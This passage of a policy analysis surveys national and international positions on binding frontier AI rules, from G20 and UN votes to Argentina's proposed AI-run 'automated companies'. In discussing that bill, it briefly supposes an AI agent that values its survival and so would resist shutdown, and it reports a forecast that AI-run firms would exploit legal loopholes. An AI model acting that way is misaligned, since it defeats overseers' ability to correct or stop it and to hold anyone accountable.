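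A regulator can avoid the first principle by deciding that existing rules are not appropriate. That principle also concerns how people use a technology, whereas the main complaint about frontier AI is that no sector regulator supervises its development. The third principle requires officials to consider the downsides of delay but doesn't specify how much weight to give them, so an official who considered them and still required a safety test would have followed it.

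The argument for existing law depends mainly on the second principle, which allows new regulation if a problem is novel and existing law can't deal with it adequately. The ministerial statement summarises this principle slightly differently, as covering matters that existing frameworks "cannot address". Because that wording leaves out "adequately", it could require a government to show that current law fails completely, which is a higher bar than the Principles set.

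Loss of control would probably meet that standard. The Hugging Face break-in exposed gaps in both hacking law and sector regulation, so a rule for containing agents during tests wouldn't duplicate an existing protection, even though hacking is already a crime.

The Principles don't specify who decides whether a consideration is novel, so in practice each government decides for itself. They also ask members to apply them flexibly and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology. The EU can therefore support the text while keeping its AI Act, and the White House can support it while opposing a disclosure bill in Utah.

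American officials presented the agreement as a success for their approach. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it "a historic moment of unity". Consensus was easier to reach because the text commits nobody to much. The Principles also represent only the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the day before the agreement, China's embassy had not said whether China would attend.

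G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami in December. If they adopted the Principles there, the text would have more political weight but still no legal force. Stan notes that national governments tend to cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. A minister could quote the opportunity-cost clause to block an AI law, or the clause on novel considerations to support one.

### A Russian draft and its 57 opponents

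UN votes are a poor guide to which countries oppose binding rules. On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, and its account comes from Russia's delegate.

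Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 countries, the same number that voted on another committee draft, about sand and dust storms.

The reasons that governments gave, as EconoTimes reports them, have little to do with whether the law should bind developers:

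| Country or group | Position | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process too soon |
| United Kingdom | Against | It lacked consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
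| Mexico | In favour | The UN should respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue |

A country's vote doesn't show whether it has binding rules or wants them. If all 27 EU members voted against, they cast nearly half of the 57 votes against, and all of them are subject to the AI Act, which is stricter on frontier developers than anything in the United States. China, which also has binding rules, voted in favour. India also voted in favour, according to the Russian site 72news, although India's foreign minister had told the General Assembly two months earlier that each nation had the right to shape its own AI ecosystem.

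The draft's title offered support for the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the Assembly had created by consensus in 2025. Only two countries voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but 57 voted against the draft nine months later. Many of the 57 seem to have objected to Russia's attempt to steer the panel's work rather than to the panel itself.

Governments also vote on AI texts for reasons unrelated to AI. Ukraine abstained in February because the panel had a Russian member. In March the United States cast the only vote against a UN text on women. Mint's *'Safe abortion'* lists "censorship language on regulating artificial intelligence" among the US objections, alongside references to gender and reproductive health. The United States also voted against the resolution on sand and dust storms because the text referred to meetings held in Tehran.

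Some governments have also become more willing to force votes. According to a United Nations summary of an earlier committee session, Denmark, speaking for the EU, regretted that members had called a vote on "almost all previously consensual resolutions". A delegate at the same session said that his country had left the negotiations and voted against texts it considered divisive. If a government routinely votes no, its vote against a particular text reveals little about its view of that text.

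The Russian draft still had to go to the full General Assembly in December. Even if the Assembly adopted it, the text would be a recommendation, so American developers would have no new duties.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call and China's alternative

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, is a more useful test of opinion. It asks for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. It also asks governments to explore creating an international institution. Norway's government says that 22 leaders supported it at the launch, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

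Unlike the Russian draft, the call directly addresses the dispute over frontier AI. Leaders who support it have at least endorsed testing models before people can use them. But the call isn't a treaty, and its supporters have promised only to explore an institution, not to give one any power. Some leaders may also find it easy to support tests that only American and Chinese companies would have to pass, so the list is better evidence of what governments want from other countries than of how they would treat their own industries.

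Norway voted against the Russian draft in November, although it had just asked for more international AI governance than the draft proposed. Judged only by the committee's voting record, Norway would therefore appear to oppose such governance, alongside the United States.

Türkiye has gone further than the Finnish-Norwegian call. President Erdoğan told the General Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged governments to negotiate a UN convention.

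China wants the UN at the centre of AI rules. At the Security Council in September, it called for limits on the technology and close cooperation on safety. According to the Russian site CNews, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help "certain major powers" to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which it wanted to host in Shanghai.

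Opponents of global governance think this supports their fear of rivals. In the General Assembly every country has one vote, and China can often win over developing countries that want better access to AI. A rule that slowed the leading developers would also help the ones behind them. China could reply that the US position is just as self-interested, since the country with the best models has the most to gain if no other country has a say in how it builds them.

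Both governments are probably following their interests, so neither position is much evidence of whether international rules would make AI safer. China's position would be more persuasive if China offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and Washington's would be more persuasive if Congress had passed the national law that Kratsios described.

Other governments will have a chance to try a different approach in 2027, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI.

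## Other countries that reject or avoid binding rules

A country that has no frontier AI law does not necessarily oppose one. Britain, Argentina, Türkiye and Barbados all have none. Argentina's president has promised AI companies that he will keep it that way, but the British government wants common global principles for AI, Türkiye wants a UN convention on AI, and Barbados's prime minister wants every state to help write the rules.

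Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so their parliaments have had little reason to consider the subject. Other governments are waiting to see how the European and American laws work, or have promised a bill but never found time for it. A government counts as an opponent only if there is some sign that it would reject a binding rule.

### Speeches, laws and signatures

Speeches are the easiest evidence of a country's position on binding rules to find, but also the weakest, since a leader can praise freedom or safety without committing to anything. A country's own law is better evidence, provided it binds model developers and not just the businesses that use their models. The international agreements a government signs or proposes help show whether it dislikes rules in general or only wants to avoid them at home.

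| Country | What its leaders say | What its law requires of developers | What it supports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No preventive regulation (Sept 2026) | Nothing specific to AI (Dec 2026) | Rejected the UN pact that proposed an AI panel (Sept 2024) |
| India | Each nation should shape its own AI ecosystem (Sept 2026) | No frontier duties, though platforms must label synthetic media (Feb 2026) | Signed the Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) |
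| Japan | Existing international principles are the model (Sept 2026) | A promotion act without fines (2025) | Led work on a voluntary code for developers (Oct 2023) |
| Nigeria | No surrender to "paranoia" (Sept 2026) | No AI law, but a bill under discussion (early 2026) | Signed the Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) |
| United Arab Emirates | Aims to lead the world in AI by 2031 (2019) | A voluntary charter (July 2024) | Signed the Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) |
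| Saudi Arabia | Wants to host the world's data centres (Apr 2025) | Voluntary ethics principles (Sept 2023) | Signed the Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) |
| Israel | Prefers sector rules and soft standards (Dec 2023) | No general AI law (Dec 2023) | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention (Sept 2024) |
| Singapore | "Not looking at regulating AI" for now (June 2023) | Voluntary guidance, most recently on agents (Jan 2026) | Signed the Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) |
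| United Kingdom | Safety cannot be left to companies (Sept 2026) | No frontier AI law (autumn 2026) | Seeks global principles through the G20 (Sept 2026) |
| South Korea | Everyone should share the benefits of AI (Sept 2026) | Safety duties for the largest models, with fines on hold (Jan 2026) | Hosted the second AI safety summit (May 2024) |
| Pakistan | Takes calls to slow down seriously, but fears "gatekeeping" (Sept 2026) | A national policy, no AI law (July 2025) | Has sought a ban on autonomous weapons (since 2013) |

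The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit in November 2023, is not binding, but its signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Some of the entries for the Gulf states, Israel and Singapore are several years old, and those governments may have changed their positions since.

Argentina is the only country in the table that resembles the Trump administration in all three columns.

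### Milei's offer to AI companies

On 4 June 2026, President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, published an article in the Financial Times inviting AI companies to Argentina. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) quotes their promise to let AI develop "without the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation". They compared the moment to 1602, when the founding of the Dutch East India Company introduced the limited liability company, and wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail.

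Jahangir and Hendrix quote Milei's offer at the UN in September: a promise not to regulate preemptively, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives.

The wording had softened a little since June. It ruled out only preventive regulation, so the government could still regulate after something went wrong. On 20 October, Sturzenegger told an AI conference that Argentina would regulate if a problem arose, according to La Nación (2026). This is close to Jensen Huang's principle of regulating only actual harm, and it leaves the same doubt about what counts as harm. Sturzenegger also called AI regulation the greatest risk to freedom that society has ever faced, and if he means that, it's hard to imagine a problem serious enough to make him regulate.

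Milei presents this policy as part of an alliance. He told the General Assembly that the West should lead AI development and that he fully agreed with Trump on this. El Día Online's *Milei prometió no regular la IA* reports that he offered the United States critical minerals, energy and skilled people.

The two governments have very different stakes, however. Washington is deciding whether to restrain the world's leading AI companies. Argentina trains no frontier model, and the New York Times reporter Emma Bubola, in an article that Infobae republished, describes it as not a significant player in AI. So far, Milei has given up a power he would rarely have used. His promise also doesn't bind his successor, and a company planning a data centre to run for twenty years has to consider several future presidents.

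### A company with no employees

The most original part of the policy is a bill that the government sent to Congress on 29 May. Its 277 articles would replace the companies law of 1972, and most of them concern ordinary businesses. According to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, the original text would create the "automated company", which operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for routine work. Such a company would have to state this in its articles of association and include the word *Automatizada* in its name.

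Under the bill, the company would be a legal person with its own property and debts, as companies already are, but the AI would not. The bill was unusual because of who could run the company. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text even allowed AI agents to fill board seats, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

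Under article 14, the company pays from its own assets for damage that its agents do to others. If an automated company owns $100,000 and its agent does $5 million of damage, the victims can recover at most 2 per cent of their losses. An ordinary limited company can leave its victims unpaid too, but they may be able to sue directors who behaved badly. The bill also treats a company's registered capital as a poor guarantee for creditors, and relies more on its real assets, its solvency and the responsibility of the people who act for it. Under the bill's first draft, an automated company might have had no such people.

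The idea came from Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic and told Bubola it was his wildest one. He thought it needed binding rules, and proposed supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability for the company, and a switch to turn the system off. The government adopted the idea, but its bill doesn't specify any of these safeguards, according to Maximiliano Firtman, an AI specialist quoted in El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*.

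### Harari, Milei and the threat of bankruptcy

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, answered Milei in the Financial Times. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* sets out both sides. Harari's main point was that executives obey the law partly because they could go to prison, and an AI system can't. He also expected AI-run companies to become experts at finding loopholes. He warned that Argentina might end up more like Batavia than Amsterdam. Batavia was the port in what is now Indonesia from which the Dutch East India Company ruled its own state. The company had an army, so the comparison is a stretch.

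Milei replied on 18 June in an official communiqué, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), which begins by reminding Harari that he had praised limited liability in *Sapiens*. Milei's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The law already punishes companies that nobody can imprison, by fining them, seizing their property or dissolving them.
2. An AI agent that values its own survival or resources would fear the same penalties.
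3. Such an agent could calculate the consequences of its actions precisely, so it might take fewer risks than a human manager.
4. AI agents will run businesses anyway, and legal recognition gives the state power over them.

The first step leaves out that fines work by taking money from a company's owners, who can then replace its managers or tell them to comply. An automated company's owners would also lose money, but no more than they had invested, and they might not understand the agent well enough to correct it.

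The second step works only if the agent cares whether it continues to exist. Safety researchers would rather not build such an agent, because it would also have a reason to resist being switched off. If the agent doesn't care, bankruptcy deters it no better than prison does. The computer scientists in Buenos Aires add that an AI system can run as several copies at once, so a court that dissolves one company may leave the same agent running another company.

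For the third step, Milei cited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, in which rules against doing harm make robots predictable. But in many of Asimov's stories, robots follow their rules and still behave in ways nobody expected.

Milei's fourth step is much better. A registered company has an address, and a court can seize its property or dissolve it. None of this is true of an agent trading from an anonymous account. But this is an argument for bringing AI agents under the law, which is odd to make while promising to keep AI unregulated. People who want to avoid the courts could also choose not to register.

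### Objections from Argentine lawyers

Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), a bulletin for lawyers, identified the hardest legal problem as how to attribute intention, liability and proof when a business has no human operators. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told the news agency EFE that a court generally has to find that somebody acted carelessly or on purpose before it can reach beyond a company's own assets, and an algorithm has no will. Even if the company registers a human as responsible, he thinks it will be hard to trace a particular decision to that person, and nobody can fully audit the system that made it.

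iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* makes the point from the victim's side. Someone whom an automated lender wrongly turns down needs a person to claim against far more than a technical explanation of the algorithm.

The government gave way on part of this. On 24 June, Sturzenegger told senators that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need identifiable humans who answer for them. The smaller parties whose votes she needed had insisted on it. El Cronista's sources say that Sturzenegger agreed and helped write the new text. By October he was describing the arrangement as human supervision with autonomous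 operation.

If a human must be named as responsible, the victim knows whom to sue but not what they have to prove. If that person is liable only for their own carelessness, Serdán's problem remains. If they are liable for everything the agent does, few people with any money will want the job, and a company could hire someone with no assets. Compulsory insurance, which was in Kargieman's version, would deal with this better than either liability rule.

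Ricardo Nissen, who twice ran the country's companies regulator under earlier governments, told a Senate committee that the bill's main purpose was to free businessmen from all responsibility. La Nación's *Senado* points out that he and Bullrich are old political enemies. The lawyer Sebastián Balbín defended the bill at the same hearing, saying the current law was designed for an economy, a technology and companies that no longer exist.

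Much of the resistance to the bill has nothing to do with AI. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja complained that it would take over provincial powers, according to El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. The Corrientes provincial senate raised the same concern in its *Resolución Nº 14*. The bill's failure therefore wouldn't show that Argentina's Congress wants to regulate AI.

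### The Argentine Congress in December 2026

The companies bill has not become law. Milei called Congress into an extra session for December, during which it may deal only with the subjects he lists. The bill isn't among his eleven subjects, which Grupo La Provincia's *Extraordinarias* (2026) lists in full, so senators can't vote on it before 2027 unless Milei adds it.

The list, also described in Radio Nacional's *El Gobierno oficializó el llamado a sesiones extraordinarias*, includes the tax incentives. The "Súper RIGI" bill offers tax benefits for investments above $1 billion in new industries, and the government hopes it will attract large data centres. The lower house passed the bill in June and the Senate changed it in November, according to Mejor Informado's *El Gobierno nacional convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). So of Milei's three promises, only the promise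 not to regulate, which needs no vote, was in effect at the start of December.

Some members of the lower house have proposed a different approach. The Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, a rival companies bill, would also provide for automated companies, but with human responsibility and safeguards for third parties. Another bill in the chamber, the *Régimen jurídico aplicable para el uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), would regulate AI sold or used in Argentina.

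Abroad, Milei's government has been hostile to UN rules without rejecting all of them. In September 2024 it dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement whose annex proposed the AI panel and dialogue, but it didn't join the United States and Paraguay in voting against the panel's members. Argentina told a UN disarmament meeting in 2025 that any rules for autonomous weapons should include human responsibility for the use of force. In a report on military AI, it also accepted that the risks need attention under international law. Its support for human responsibility over weapons is in tension with its proposal, about a year later, for a company that no human would have to answer for, though the government can defend the difference because a weapon is more dangerous than most companies.

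### India, Japan and Nigeria

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them. A government could use that argument to justify strict rules as easily as none. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before offering untested models to Indian users, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. In its guidelines of November 2025, the ministry rejected a separate AI law for the time being. In February 2026, however, it required online platforms to label synthetic media. India will therefore write a binding rule when it sees a particular harm, and is better described as undecided about regulating frontier AI than as opposed to it.

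Japan's AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, is meant mainly to promote the technology. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and advise the companies involved. The law asks businesses to cooperate and sets no fines. The government explained the law by saying that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, and that many Japanese people were nervous about it.

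At the UN, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, through which Japan and other governments wrote a code of conduct for developers in 2023. The code asks developers to test advanced models before and after release, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Californian and European law require much the same. Japan accepts most of these precautions but prefers to enforce them through reputation rather than penalties. This may work better with a few large Japanese companies that deal with the government every year than with an American developer.

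Nigeria's leaders sound closer to Milei. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement to the General Assembly, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." But he also acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, and Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. Early in 2026 its legislators were discussing a digital economy bill that would let regulators oversee AI systems and fine the companies that provide them. The bill's progress suggests that the government does not oppose regulation on principle. Shettima seems to object that rich countries talk about danger when Nigeria wants the technology for its hospitals, schools and farms.

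### The Gulf states, Israel and Singapore

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have published ethics principles and charters that no court enforces, but both governments have direct influence over their main AI developers. An institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the country's largest AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the kingdom's main developer. The rulers of both countries can therefore stop a training run without a statute. Outsiders, however, can't read their instructions or challenge them in court.

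Both countries want to host data centres for the rest of the world. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data there under their own countries' laws. A data centre in Saudi Arabia might then be subject to European or American rules. The draft is meant to attract customers who already have regulators, so it is more a way of accepting other countries' rules than of avoiding them.

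Israel's policy of December 2023 left AI to existing regulators and preferred flexible standards to a general law, mostly because Israel has a large start-up industry. Nine months later, Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it did not oppose international rules at that point.

Singapore publishes detailed guidance and free testing software, and has matched its own framework to the American government's so that companies can satisfy both. This makes sense for a small trading country whose companies have to follow whatever rules their customers' governments adopt. It does pass binding rules where it sees an immediate danger, and in 2024 its parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. Singapore therefore looks like what defenders of light-touch regulation describe, though it has not yet had to decide whether the risk of losing control of AI also needs a law.

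### Britain, South Korea and Pakistan

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election, but no bill has followed. The government still argues for one, as Ed Miliband did when he told the Security Council that safety could not be left to the companies.

At home, however, Britain leaves much of the responsibility for frontier AI safety to developers. Its AI Security Institute is one of the best in the world at testing frontier models, but it depends on developers for access and can't stop a release. The government has failed to keep its promise to legislate, which is different from promising not to, but developers' legal duties are the same in either case.

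South Korea has gone further than Britain but gets less credit for it. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for handling incidents. The threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's, with some further conditions. But the highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with annual sales of $47 billion takes in every 14 seconds or so. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

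The Korean act is still binding, because the state can order a developer to correct a violation and fine it for refusing. The government has relaxed enforcement to give companies time to prepare, not because it objects to the duties. If there are still no fines in 2028, that explanation will be harder to believe.

Pakistan has a national AI policy and no frontier developer. Its fear of gatekeeping may lead it to oppose some binding rules but not others. It could support mandatory tests for American developers without losing anything, whereas a ban on open-weight models would take away the best models that Pakistanis can run on their own machines. Since 2013, Pakistan has wanted a binding international ban on autonomous weapons, which its rival India might buy.

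### Investment, chips and room to catch up

Sturzenegger has said that if European countries and American states impose strict limits, Argentina could become a land of deregulated possibilities. His model is Ireland, whose tax and company laws attracted technology firms, according to El Cronista's *Reforma clave*. But Ireland also offered those firms a base inside the European Union, where they could sell to hundreds of millions of customers if they followed EU rules. A company that registers in Buenos Aires and sells to Europeans will have to follow the same rules without getting anything like Ireland's access to the market.

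There is also little sign that regulation keeps investors out of Argentina. The obstacles Bubola lists are a fragile electricity grid, currency controls and the cost of new power lines. OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a large Argentine data centre in 2025, months before Milei promised in the Financial Times to keep AI unregulated. The promise may still help a little, since a company choosing between two similar sites will prefer the one with the friendlier government.

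Access to American technology matters more to the Gulf states, which have plenty of money and electricity but need American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both countries have almost no AI law of their own, but to get the chips they accepted strict, binding US rules on security and reporting.

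Agreeing with Washington about regulation doesn't guarantee access, however. The June export directive took Fable 5 off the market eight days after Milei's article appeared, and Argentina got no exemption.

Countries that are behind in AI have a further reason to avoid rules at home. A local start-up may be years away from training anything dangerous, and the government doesn't want to burden it with duties meant for OpenAI. Thresholds like California's mostly prevent this, so it is a much stronger argument against broad AI laws than against a narrow frontier law.

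### Regulating without frontier developers

A country like Argentina can regulate AI by setting conditions for selling a model to its citizens, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. But its market of about 46 million people gives it much less bargaining power than the EU has.

Argentina can also regulate agents that act on its territory. For example, automated companies would exist only under Argentine law, so Congress could require each one to have insurance or an off switch. No foreign government could do this as easily. Argentina's own choices give it more to regulate in this area than most countries have.

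Data centres could give it a more direct part in frontier AI. The project that OpenAI discussed in 2025 was for up to 500 megawatts. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is enough for 250,000 chips. A modern chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might make use of 40 per cent of that, so together they would perform

250,000 × 0.4 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 2.5 × 10^20 operations a second.

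They would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in less than five days. If the centre were ever built and used for training, the Argentine state could inspect the building, demand incident reports or cut off the power. By keeping Milei's promise, Argentina would then give up the chance to supervise work happening on its own territory.

Abu Dhabi is much closer to having that choice. The campus it is building with American companies is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, ten times the size of the Argentine project. The UAE could make safety tests a condition of using the campus, but American developers could train their models elsewhere, and the US government could block the chip exports.
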